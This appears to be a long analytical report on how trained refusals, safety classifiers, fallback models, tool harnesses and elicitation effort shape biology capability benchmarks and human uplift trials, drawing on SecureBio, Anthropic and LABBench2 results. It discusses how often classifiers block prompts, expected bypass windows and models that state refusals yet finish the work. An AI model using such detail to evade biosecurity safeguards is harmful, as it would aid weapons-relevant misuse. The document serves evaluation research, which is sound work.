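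Those three models scored between 94.3% and 96.0% on MedQA, so all three would be right on between about 85% and 94% of a random selection of its questions. The 83% figure is just below this range, and the 258 questions include ones that Fable 5 got wrong, which were probably harder than average. The questions it refused were therefore probably of about average difficulty, and its corrected score of 96.6% is probably close to what it would have scored if it had answered every question. The same may not be true of a virology test, where more questions are sensitive.

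Testers can see which way a corrected score is biased by checking how other models did on the refused questions, as in the MedQA comparison. They can also compare the models only on questions that all of them answered. This makes the ranking fairer, but it leaves out the sensitive questions, which often matter most for judging risk.

The most direct check is to give the refused questions to a helpful-only version of the same model, as was done with GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio now has a policy of asking developers for versions without filters or safety training, and it reports which configurations it received. OpenAI gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals. The center found no broad increase in dangerous biological capability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

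Even this check is imperfect, because a helpful-only version may differ from the product in more than its refusals. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them.

### Partial refusals

The formulas so far score a refused question as zero. This works for most question sets but can fail on longer computer tasks, where a model may refuse part of the work and do the rest. On these tasks, SecureBio counts a reply as a refusal if the model declines, or if it answers only in part and cites safety concerns.

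GPT-5.5 refused much more on SecureBio's computer tasks than on its question sets. One collection, ABC-Bench, has three tasks that combine biology with programming. On one of them, GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused in 23% of its attempts. SecureBio found that it typically still submitted a partly correct answer in those attempts. SecureBio reports one ABC-Bench score that counts refused attempts as zero and another that leaves them out, so neither includes credit for those answers.

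Refusals also affect which models a general claim about ABC-Bench covers. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) said that models matched the median human expert on its tasks, "at least those that don't refuse". This claim is about refusal-corrected performance, and the qualification applies to some of the strongest models, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic typically refuse two of the three tasks at high rates.

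SecureBio's other collection, ABLE, has nine tasks that follow a protein-design project from planning to checking the results. GPT-5.5 refused at high rates on most of them. SecureBio graded whatever the model produced, then calculated a separate corrected score that left out every run with a refusal statement. On three tasks, the accuracy across all runs was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, so some refused runs must have received credit. If they had received none, a model that refused 80% of its runs could score at most 20%.

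Every GPT-5.5 run on the planning task contained a refusal statement, yet many replies still met some of the marking criteria. The task has no corrected score because there were no unrefused runs to average. On another task, the model sometimes stated a refusal but kept using its tools and completed part or all of the work. SecureBio judged GPT-5.5 to be level with other leading models on ABLE after correcting for refusals, but cautioned that it was difficult to draw conclusions from so few unrefused runs.

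If refused replies can earn credit, the score is (1 − r) × p + r × c, where c is the average credit those replies earn. With p = 0.70, r = 0.35 and c = 0.30, the score would be 0.56, compared with 0.455 if refusals counted as zero. The higher figure measures deployed assistance better, because a user can use whatever the reply contains. It still measures the capability ceiling poorly, because a partial answer may leave out things the model knows.

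The scientists who talked with GPT-5.5 for SecureBio noticed that the model consistently moved high-risk requests towards safer answers, but those answers occasionally still contained dual-use information. A refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show how much information the model withheld.

The refusal rate also depends on how testers classify these mixed replies. For a test of refusals, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model called Beam, uses nearly the opposite of SecureBio's definition. It counts any reply that substantively addresses the request as a non-refusal, even if the reply is incomplete, wrong or full of warnings.

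Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions in full and gets 42 of those right. It flatly refuses another 20 and gives partial answers with safety warnings to the last 20, and four of these partial answers earn the mark. Under SecureBio's definition, the refusal rate is 40% and the corrected score is 42 out of 60, or 70%. Under the definition in the Beam report, the refusal rate is 20% and the corrected score is 46 out of 80, or 57.5%.

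## Safeguards around the model

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters off, so the tests counted only the model's own refusals. Public users are also subject to the filters, and sometimes to other controls that depend on who the user is. These safeguards can block answers that the model itself would not refuse, and a developer can change them without changing the model.

### Layers outside the weights

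An input classifier reads a user's request, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it. Both are usually smaller than the main model, and developers train them to recognise certain kinds of content. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes precautions for models that might help people with basic scientific training make a weapon. The classifiers work in real time, so they have to be fast. Slower, more powerful classifiers search for misuse afterwards.

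The safeguards on Anthropic's newest models check for patterns across many requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A single benchmark question is unlikely to trigger such a check, but eight weeks of related questions from one trial participant might.

The application can add another safeguard through its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its chat website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A tester who uses the same model through the API, the interface for programmers, would normally not get this improvement.

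Developers also restrict who can use a model. Before Anthropic exempts a customer from its classifiers, staff check that the organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps its systems secure. Governments can restrict access as well. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, some US organisations regained access only after the US government approved.

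Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so removing them takes another variant of the model, such as a helpful-only one. A developer can switch off a classifier for only one customer or one subject. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described a plan to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still on.

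"Safeguards off" can therefore mean several things, and a careful tester records which layer stopped each answer. SecureBio labels each refusal on ABC-Bench, its collection of computer tasks, as either a "content filter" or a "model refusal". The two often affect the result differently: GPT-5.5's own refusals frequently came with a partial answer, whereas a filter usually stops or diverts the whole reply.

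Filters can greatly affect benchmark results. Before deploying its classifiers in May 2025, Anthropic ran them on three sets of prompts and on sample answers. It counted a prompt as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the answer.

| Source of the prompts | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a question set that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 72.3% |
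| Anthropic's internal biology uplift trial | 100% |

With 72.3% of the VCT blocked, a model that answered every remaining question correctly would have a raw score of 27.7%, not far above the virologists' average. Anthropic had not expected to block the whole VCT, because SecureBio had left out the most hazardous material.

The same classifiers would have blocked every prompt from the uplift trial. A benchmark run with these classifiers on would still have produced some evidence about the model's knowledge, but the trial would have produced almost none, because the model could not have answered the participants.

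### Diverted requests in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it intentionally blocked almost all biology requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, and building a precise classifier would have taken weeks or months more. Anthropic released the model with a very broad classifier so that people in other fields could use it in the meantime.

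When a classifier flags a biology request, the user still gets a reply, but from a fallback model, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable in biology. Opus 5 came out only in July, and flagged requests originally went to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's launch post.

The broad classifier flagged many harmless questions. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* mentions users whose ordinary requests triggered the safeguards, and some whose sessions stopped mid-task.

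On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then generated new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

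Most of the benefit went to everyday questions, such as what a blood test means or how a disease causes its symptoms. Fable 5 continued to divert requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology research. The classifier also kept a safety margin, so it still blocked some requests that were very probably harmless.

The 85% figure is an average over everything Anthropic counted as a biology fallback. A nurse or a student would probably have noticed a large change in August, while a virologist may have noticed little difference.

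Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If Fable 5.1 blocked as many as Fable 5 did after the August update, and if both figures applied to the same mix of requests, then of every 100 requests diverted in June, 15 would still have been diverted in August and nine in November. Most biology research tasks were still diverted, and Opus 5 still answered them.

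### What a trial on the public product would measure

Suppose researchers had asked novices to plan a virology experiment in the summer of 2026 and given half of them Fable 5. Opus would have answered most of that group's questions. The researchers would have published the result under Fable 5's name, although it would mainly have been evidence about Opus.

A benchmark run can go wrong in the same way. If d is the share of questions that the system diverts, p is the main model's accuracy on the questions it keeps and f is the fallback model's accuracy on the diverted ones, then:

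- score with fallback = (1 − d) × p + d × f

If the system diverts every question, d is 1 and the score is f. Going by Anthropic's VCT scores for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, a tester of Fable 5 could then have measured about 47% in June and 59% in early August, without any change to Fable 5 itself. These figures are probably a little high for the public product, because Anthropic may have tested versions of Opus with fewer safeguards.

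The score also depends on whether the tester sets Fable 5 to refuse flagged prompts, an option described in *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Each flagged question would score zero if the model refused it, but would get the score for Opus's answer if the tester allowed the fallback.

How much a fallback weakens the help depends on the task. Opus 5 and Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, score about the same on the VCT. Opus 5 was three points ahead on Anthropic's older version of the test, while Mythos 5 led 59% to 55% on an updated version that supports newer reasoning settings. A novice with a troubleshooting question might therefore lose little by getting Opus 5's answer. The loss could be much greater on a long design project, since Mythos 5 completed a 24-hour protein task that Opus 5 failed to finish.

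Timing would make such a trial even harder to interpret. If an eight-week trial like Hong and colleagues' had begun on the day Fable 5 came out, it would have finished on August 4, three days before the classifier update, but the fallback model would have changed during the trial. If it had started two weeks later, the update would have arrived in the seventh week. Participants who left their simpler biology questions until the end would then have had a stronger assistant than those who asked early.

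The August update would probably have made little difference to a virology trial, because Fable 5 diverted virology questions both before and after it. The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would have mattered more. In a trial about general health or basic biology, the update would probably have mattered more than the change of Opus model. To separate the effects of the two changes afterwards, the organisers would need a log of which model answered each message.

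### One model under two names

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models share the same weights, which makes the effect of the outer safeguards easier to see. Anthropic introduced the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. In the September pair, Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biological safeguards. Vetted researchers can apply for Mythos 5.1 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which relaxes those safeguards.

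The system card for the September pair describes Mythos 5.1 in two different ways. In the summary, Anthropic calls it the same model as Fable "with more permissive safeguards". In the section on test methods, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards" and reflects the model's underlying capabilities.

The second description can't be literally true of trained refusals. Anthropic found that refusals could lower the model's results in expert tests, uplift trials and automated tests on known biological weapons. For these evaluations, it took several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. So the September results came from three configurations.

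| Configuration | Trained refusals | Biology filters | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | Strict | General public |
| Mythos 5.1 | Yes | Relaxed | Vetted organisations |
| Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Mostly removed | None | Anthropic and its testers |

Even the helpful-only snapshot refused, or did worse than it could have, on a small share of the biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

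Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so comparing them shows the effect of the filters alone. In Anthropic's published comparison of the November versions, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks done on a computer. Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

The difference of less than a point doesn't show how much the safeguards affect biology work, because the benchmark covers scientific work in general and the filters may have affected only a few of its tasks. For a test of protein design, the same page gives 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and no score for Fable 5.2. It also gives 82.6% for Opus 5.5, labelled "without safeguards". A member of the public who asks Fable 5.2 to design a protein will probably get an answer from Opus 5.

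Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* disclosed a similar mismatch. The results came from Mythos and Opus models, at a time when Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, blocked research tasks in the life sciences. They were evidence of what the models could do for Anthropic's own scientists, but most outside scientists could not have reproduced them with Fable.

### The BioTIER comparison

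SecureBio's BioTIER prompts test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones. Experts sorted the prompts into these two groups. A good system scores highly on both, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless to biologists.

In April 2026, SecureBio compared a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4. The two answered a similar share of the harmless prompts, but the checkpoint refused fewer of the harmful ones. On its own, this would suggest that OpenAI had made its model less safe.

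SecureBio tested GPT-5.4 with its safety classifiers on and a GPT-5.5 checkpoint with them off, so GPT-5.4's figure reflected two layers of protection and GPT-5.5's only one. SecureBio concluded that the comparison did not clearly show how well GPT-5.5 would refuse harmful requests once deployed.

Comparing a model tested with a classifier to one tested without it can be misleading. If a model refuses a share m of harmful prompts and a classifier catches a share c of the rest, together they stop m + (1 − m) × c. As an invented example, suppose an older model refuses 60% by itself and its classifier catches 70% of the rest. Together they stop 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70, or 88%. A newer model that refuses 75% without a classifier would look worse, although it refuses more than the older model does by itself. With the same classifier, again catching 70% of the rest, it would reach 92.5%.

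The comparison on harmless prompts has the same problem, but here it favored GPT-5.5. Classifiers block some harmless requests by mistake, and only GPT-5.4 had its classifiers on. If the two models did equally well under those conditions, GPT-5.5 may be slightly less willing to help once its own classifiers are running. To find out, SecureBio would have needed to test both models with classifiers, or both without them.

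### Whether to test with the safeguards on

The main argument for testing a model without safeguards is that safeguards sometimes fail, and a developer needs to know beforehand whether the model is dangerous without them. In May 2025, Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known way to bypass its classifiers would exist on at most 10–20% of days.

Filters also change faster than researchers can run trials. Anthropic changed Fable's biology safeguards twice in the five months after launch, and changed the fallback model too. A June result from the public product would have been partly out of date by August, while one from the unguarded model would still have applied to the same weights.

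If a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer's classifiers and account checks don't apply. Anthropic also warns that others can train a new model on Claude's answers and reproduce some of its abilities without its safeguards.

Most people use the product with its safeguards on, so a trial without them could find a large benefit for novices that ordinary customers would not get. Tests without safeguards also can't show whether the safeguards work. Anthropic reports that in a small preliminary trial, people using a model with weakened safeguards did no better than people with only the internet, while people using a model without safeguards did significantly better. A trial without safeguards may therefore overestimate what someone would gain if the safeguards partly failed.

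A trial with safeguards on is also biased, because its participants are volunteers who have agreed to follow rules. Most will accept a block and look elsewhere, while someone with bad intentions may keep trying. The trial would then measure how much the product helps a cooperative person, which is useful to know but is not the risk that the safeguards are meant to reduce.

Anyone with an account can test the public product, but outsiders need the developer's permission to use a version without safeguards. Anthropic says it lets external evaluators test versions with safety training, without it, or both. However, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company disclosed no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside groups a near-final version to review for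 other risks.

For a long and expensive human trial, the case for switching off the outer filters seems stronger. Researchers can keep the participants' messages and the model's answers, then run any classifier over them later to see how many it would have stopped. Anthropic checked its internal trial this way, and the classifiers blocked 100% of the prompts or sample answers. Researchers can repeat the check whenever the classifier changes, without running the trial again. If the filters are on during the trial and block most answers, there is no record of what the model would have written.

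Running classifiers over old conversations doesn't show what participants would have done after a block. They might have given up, searched the web or carried on with the fallback model's answer. To learn that, researchers would need to add a third group that uses the public product at the same time as the other two, and log every block and fallback.

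## Tools, prompting and effort

Two testers can get very different scores from the same model snapshot with the same safeguards if they run it in different software. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To open a file, run a calculation or look up a paper, it needs this surrounding software, called a harness, to carry out the action and return the result.

### What a harness adds

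The simplest harness sends the model each question once and grades the answer. Testers can also change the prompt, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts or the tools.

A prompt often contains more than the question. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on parts of LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark on practical biology research, and showed it ten worked examples before most of the questions. Small instructions can also affect scores. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder successor to LAB-Bench, with more than 1,900 tasks. Its protocol questions ask the model to name only one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes.

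Testers set reasoning effort either as a level, such as "high", or as a budget of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. More effort usually helps with hard questions, but it can also change how often a model refuses. Opus 4.5 refused 0.27% of harmless requests about sensitive topics with extended thinking on and 0.18% with it off. Anthropic found the increase mainly in a few areas, including chemical weapons and cybersecurity. Both rates are low, but the difference might be larger on a benchmark of only sensitive questions.

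Averaging ten runs gives a steadier estimate of what a model usually does, while taking the best of five gives a higher score. If a model had the same chance p of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Opus 4.5 completed 65.3% of the tasks in a web-browsing benchmark on its first attempt, so the formula gives 98.6% completed within four attempts. The actual figure was 72.4%, because the model tended to fail the same tasks each time. A tester can also use an answer key to pick the best attempt, but a novice in a laboratory doesn't have one.

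Tools make the largest visible difference. With code execution, a model can calculate an answer it would otherwise have to estimate. With web search, it can look up facts it can't reproduce from its training. Some harnesses also include specialist software. SecureBio, for example, gives models access to other AI systems that predict or design protein structures for ABLE, its collection of protein-design tasks.

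### An ABC-Bench run from prompt to score

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly elaborate harness. The benchmark's tasks are routine DNA design, more hazardous sequence design, and programming a laboratory robot to carry out a standard procedure for joining pieces of DNA.

The harness first sends a prompt that describes the robot, the liquids on its deck and the required format of the answer. The prompt also lists the available tools: a command line, Python, web search and the robot manufacturer's simulator. (The hazardous design task has a sequence-search program instead of the simulator.)

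The model then works in a loop known as ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". It writes a sentence about its plan and calls a tool, for example to open the instruction manual. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model summarises what it has found, chooses the next step and calls another tool. After some rounds it has a draft program, which it can test in the simulator and correct.

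When the model submits its program, grading software checks whether the code runs and whether it uses the right liquids, volumes and incubation. The program earns partial credit for each criterion it meets. Liu and colleagues repeated each task ten times at the highest effort the developer allowed and reported averages corrected for refusals.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.00 on the robot task, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.73 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.51. Sonnet 4's standard error was 0.14. If that comes from ten runs, the standard deviation was about 0.44 (0.14 × √10), close to the maximum for scores between 0 and 1, so most runs must have ended in near-complete success or near-complete failure. A user who asked Sonnet 4 once could have got either.

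The human experts averaged only 0.20 on this task, but they worked under different conditions. They had up to five hours, access to the internet but not AI, and an earlier version of the instructions with more hints about the method. On the two design tasks, they had to write Python code, although a biologist would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the experts' scores, but they corrected simple slips in the experts' code, such as wrong indentation, before marking it. SecureBio noticed similar slips in GPT-5.5's submissions.

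The models kept looking online for the manual for the DNA-joining kit, but their web tool couldn't retrieve it, so the testers put a copy in the working environment. Without that copy, a failed download could have looked like poor knowledge of biology.

A separate experiment with a real robot suggests that, even with this harness, not every model performed as well as it could. A person gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the kit's instructions and webcam photographs of the robot, then tried to run the programs it wrote. If a program failed to load, the person pasted the error message back and asked for a revision. All three attempts produced correctly joined DNA, a better result than the model achieved in the simulated task. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model often did not check its work in the simulator, although it had the tool to do so.

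Three successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a model with a 37% success rate would succeed three times in a row about one time in twenty. But the comparison shows how a person who doesn't know much biology can improve a model's performance by running its program and reporting what went wrong.

### Set-ups in benchmarks and trials

ABC-Bench fits fairly well with the assumption that a benchmark shows a model at its best, with every tool available, while people in a trial have only a chat window. Many question sets do not fit that assumption.

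The original LAB-Bench dates from 2024, when models had little access to search. According to Laurent and colleagues, it used multiple-choice answers to make marking easier, pasted DNA sequences into the prompt and supplied each figure as a separate image. Anthropic ran four parts of it on Opus 4.5 in November 2025 without search or bioinformatics tools, although it generally gave models search tools for knowledge tests.

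A test can be less realistic if the model has no search tool. One part of LAB-Bench asks models to find an error that the question writers have put into a published laboratory protocol. Ho and Berg point out that someone doing the work could look up the correct protocol. A model without search has to answer from memory.

The table compares several set-ups.

| Test | Tools | Effort or time |
|---|---|---|
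| LAB-Bench parts, Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Image cropping for figure questions; no search or biology software | Extended thinking |
| Question sets, GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) | None described | Extra-high reasoning effort; at least ten runs averaged |
| ABC-Bench, models (Liu and colleagues) | Python and command line; some tasks add web search, sequence search or a robot simulator | Highest available effort; ten runs averaged |
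| ABC-Bench, human experts (Liu and colleagues) | Python and the internet, but no AI | Up to five hours per task |
| Wet-lab trial, participants with models | The internet and models from three companies | Eight weeks |

In several ways, the trial participants had the best set-up in the table. They could ask a second model when the first one failed, watch a video of the technique and come back the next day with a new result. But they had to write their own prompts and decide when to search or ask again.

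The set-up can also vary within a single chart. Ho and Berg plotted the rise of biology scores over time using data from Justen's 2025 benchmark paper, the original LAB-Bench paper and Anthropic's system card, among others. If the sources used different prompts or tools, part of the rise could come from better testing. Comparisons between companies have a similar weakness. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic generally takes scores for other developers' models from those developers' publications or public leaderboards.

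### The size of the effect

The public leaderboard on Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* page gives results for the same models with and without tools. The runs with tools also used high reasoning effort.

| Model | Without tools | With tools and high effort | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 60.9% | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2% | 58.3% | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56.4% | 16.0 |
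| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 51.9% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5% | 47.1% | 14.6 |

Opus 4.5 scored lowest both with and without tools, but its score with tools was higher than any model's score without them. Opus 4.6 scored 2.4 points higher than Opus 4.5 without tools and 4.8 points higher with them, but adding tools to either model raised its score by far more. Tools also changed the ranking, and GPT-5.2 rose from fourth place to first.

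The two columns don't cover exactly the same questions. For the first four models, the score without tools is an average over all 15 parts of the benchmark, and the score with tools is an average over 14. This difference can't explain the gains, which would still be between 12 and 22 points if each model had scored zero on the missing part.

It is harder to separate the effects of tools and extra reasoning because both changed at once, but the types of question give some indication. Laurent and colleagues found large gains on questions that depend on a particular research paper, patent or clinical trial. The question writers designed these so that only the source would supply the answer, which a model can't work out by reasoning more if it hasn't read the source. Tools also raised scores on DNA sequence and cloning questions and narrowed the differences between models. Code execution probably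 explains much of this, since processing thousands of DNA letters requires exact copying and counting.

Search helped less with questions about specialist databases and the supplementary files of papers. The best scores on the leaderboard were 45.3% for databases and 36.8% for supplementary files, compared with 93.3% for clinical trials. Models often found the right website or paper but failed to extract the information from it.

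Search can also inflate a score if the model finds the answer key. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, Anthropic flagged correct answers where Opus 4.5 might have found the solution online, reviewed them by hand and marked the confirmed cases as wrong.

The gains on LABBench2 probably overstate what tools would add on the VCT, which leaves out questions that non-experts could answer by searching. Code also helps little with VCT questions, such as why a cell culture died. The gains may overstate the effect on an uplift trial even more, because participants without a model can search for the same papers. Tools are more likely to widen the gap between the groups if they do something a novice cannot easily do with a browser, such as writing and testing an analysis program.

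### Images

Most VCT questions include an image, so how a harness handles images affects a large part of the score. SecureBio also reports results for the text-only questions separately, which avoids penalising models that read images badly. Comparing these results with the full score doesn't isolate the effect of images, because the text-only questions may be easier or harder for other reasons.

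Laurent and colleagues made a better comparison for figures and tables from research papers. They gave the model the figure or table itself, the whole paper as a PDF, or nothing, so that it had to find the paper first. According to Edison Scientific, the best scores in these three conditions were 66.3%, 64.4% and 42.6% for figures, and 95.0%, 88.0% and 70.0% for tables. The best scores fell only a few points when models had to find the right figure within a paper, and about 20 more when they also had to find the paper.

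The model has the easiest of these set-ups when a novice uploads a photo of a failed experiment. But many of the wet-lab participants who had access to models never did this, so the models often had to rely on a beginner's description.

Even when a model has the image, its score depends on its tools and reasoning budget. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on figure questions from LAB-Bench, first without tools or extended thinking, then with an image-cropping tool and a budget of 32,768 reasoning tokens. Opus rose from 54.9% to 69.2% and Sonnet from 52.3% to 63.7%, so Opus's lead grew from 2.6 to 5.5 percentage points.

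Again, two things changed at once, so the cropping tool may account for most of the lead or very little of it. Anthropic concludes from the growing lead, and from an older model's results, that stronger models gain more from tools. If so, question sets without tools will understate the progress from one model to the next.

### Specialist agents

Some developers build agents for a particular field. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in steps. Liu and colleagues mention several in biology, including Biomni, a general biomedical agent, and CRISPR-GPT, which helps plan gene-editing experiments. These agents combine a language model with software, databases and procedures that biologists use, so users don't have to assemble these themselves.

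A trial's tools can become outdated even if the underlying model does not. Biomni's developers published their preprint in June 2025, and another biomedical agent, STELLA, followed in July. CRISPR-GPT appeared in a journal in February 2026. The organisers of the wet-lab trial had to choose which tools to offer before they could know which specialist agents would prove useful, and they could not offer any agent released after the trial ended.

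Testers can rerun a benchmark with a new agent, but replaying the questions from a human trial would be less informative, because an agent changes what people ask for. Participants might ask a chatbot how to design a piece of DNA, but ask an agent for the finished design and never see the intermediate steps.

It is unclear how much a specialist agent adds to a recent general model with good tools. ABC-Bench tested only general models, and several had near-perfect scores on its two less hazardous tasks. Specialist agents may help more with long, exacting sequence work, where Laurent and colleagues expect purpose-built software to make models substantially more reliable. A novice in the lab would probably benefit most during planning and design, because an agent that runs software can't do the physical work.

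### Best-effort elicitation

To show that a model is below a danger threshold, a developer has to show that it tested the model properly. Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic applies several of its test thresholds to a "well-elicited" model. This standard, often called best-effort elicitation, means that testers have seriously tried to bring out what the model can do, with suitable tools, prompts and reasoning effort, and without letting refusals hide its ability.

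For Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran the automated biology tests with various tools and harnesses, studied the failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. It used extended thinking in most tests and, as with its later models, took the highest score from any snapshot, including helpful-only ones. This was a considerable effort, but a different team might have found a better prompt or tool.

No one can prove that a model has reached its ceiling, the best score it could achieve with any possible set-up, because no one can try every prompt and every combination of tools, including tools that don't exist yet. Apart from luck, the best score testers find can't exceed the ceiling, but it could fall short by an unknown amount. The main exception is a perfect score, such as Sonnet 4.6's 1.00 on the robot task, which can't be improved on. However, the test can't distinguish a model with a perfect score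 from a more capable one.

Testers can gather evidence that a score is close to the best a model can do. If five capable teams spend a month trying to raise the score and it barely moves, the model is less likely to have a large hidden ability. But prompting advice that worked for one model may not suit the next. Liu and colleagues found that detailed hints about method helped earlier models on ABC-Bench, while later models did better with a simpler prompt. A tester who keeps the old prompt for a fair comparison may therefore underestimate the newer model, while one who changes it can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the model.

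Technical faults can also lower a score, and if no one notices them, the result may be mistaken for a lack of ability. In the LABBench2 tests, GPT-5.2 Pro could not receive the necessary file types through OpenAI's API, which lowered its results on questions that came with files. Laurent and colleagues noticed and reported this problem.

As with sandbagging, these doubts affect low scores much more than high ones, because better elicitation can't take away an ability a model has already shown. Anthropic's LAB-Bench threshold required Opus 4.5 to match or beat humans on all four parts, and the model did so on three. It fell short on the figure questions, where cropping and extra reasoning had already added 14 points. It is unknown whether a better image tool would have taken the model over the threshold.

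Readers can't judge how much a low score might rise unless developers describe the set-up in detail. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that system cards often left out what elicitation the testers had used and whether it was sufficient, even though such details seem unlikely to help anyone cause harm.

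## Wet-lab trials and what their configurations can explain

A poor result in a human trial can come from the trial's configuration rather than from the model. The wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues is the most useful one to check for this because it is the largest and few people expected its result.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. Participants were then randomly assigned, 77 to the model group and 76 to the internet group, and could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

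Participants had five tasks. The first, a warm-up, was to measure very small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA into plasmids (small rings of DNA), and use cells to produce a harmless virus. Together, these three model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample.

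Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included things they didn't need, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet group. Neither group could use email or messaging to ask anyone for help.

The completion rates were 5.2% with models (four people) and 6.6% with only the internet (five people). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about 76% of the time.

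| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly (cloning) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear benefit, with a P value of 0.059. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group (P = 0.025). However, leaving out dropouts can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several outcomes.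 The models probably helped people grow cells, but the evidence is not conclusive.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps in a task depend on each other. Someone who never starts a task counts against their group at every later step.

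After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anywhere from cutting that chance by about a quarter to more than doubling it, although they put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. The estimate partly depends on assuming that results on one task are informative about the others.

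The trial had little power because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. With 75 people per group, the trial would have detected that difference nine times out of ten. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, about a third of the planned rate. At that rate, the trial would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to about 17% completion, roughly one time in four.

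Outside forecasters had also expected more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. But the ratio of their two figures, about 1.3, is close to the pooled estimate, so they may have mainly overestimated the novices rather than the models.

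### Safety classifiers and trained refusals

The safety classifiers can't explain why the model group did no better, because they were off, which could only have made the models more helpful than the public products. The evidence for this is strong, since Hong and colleagues state it in their paper and Active Site repeats it in its own account.

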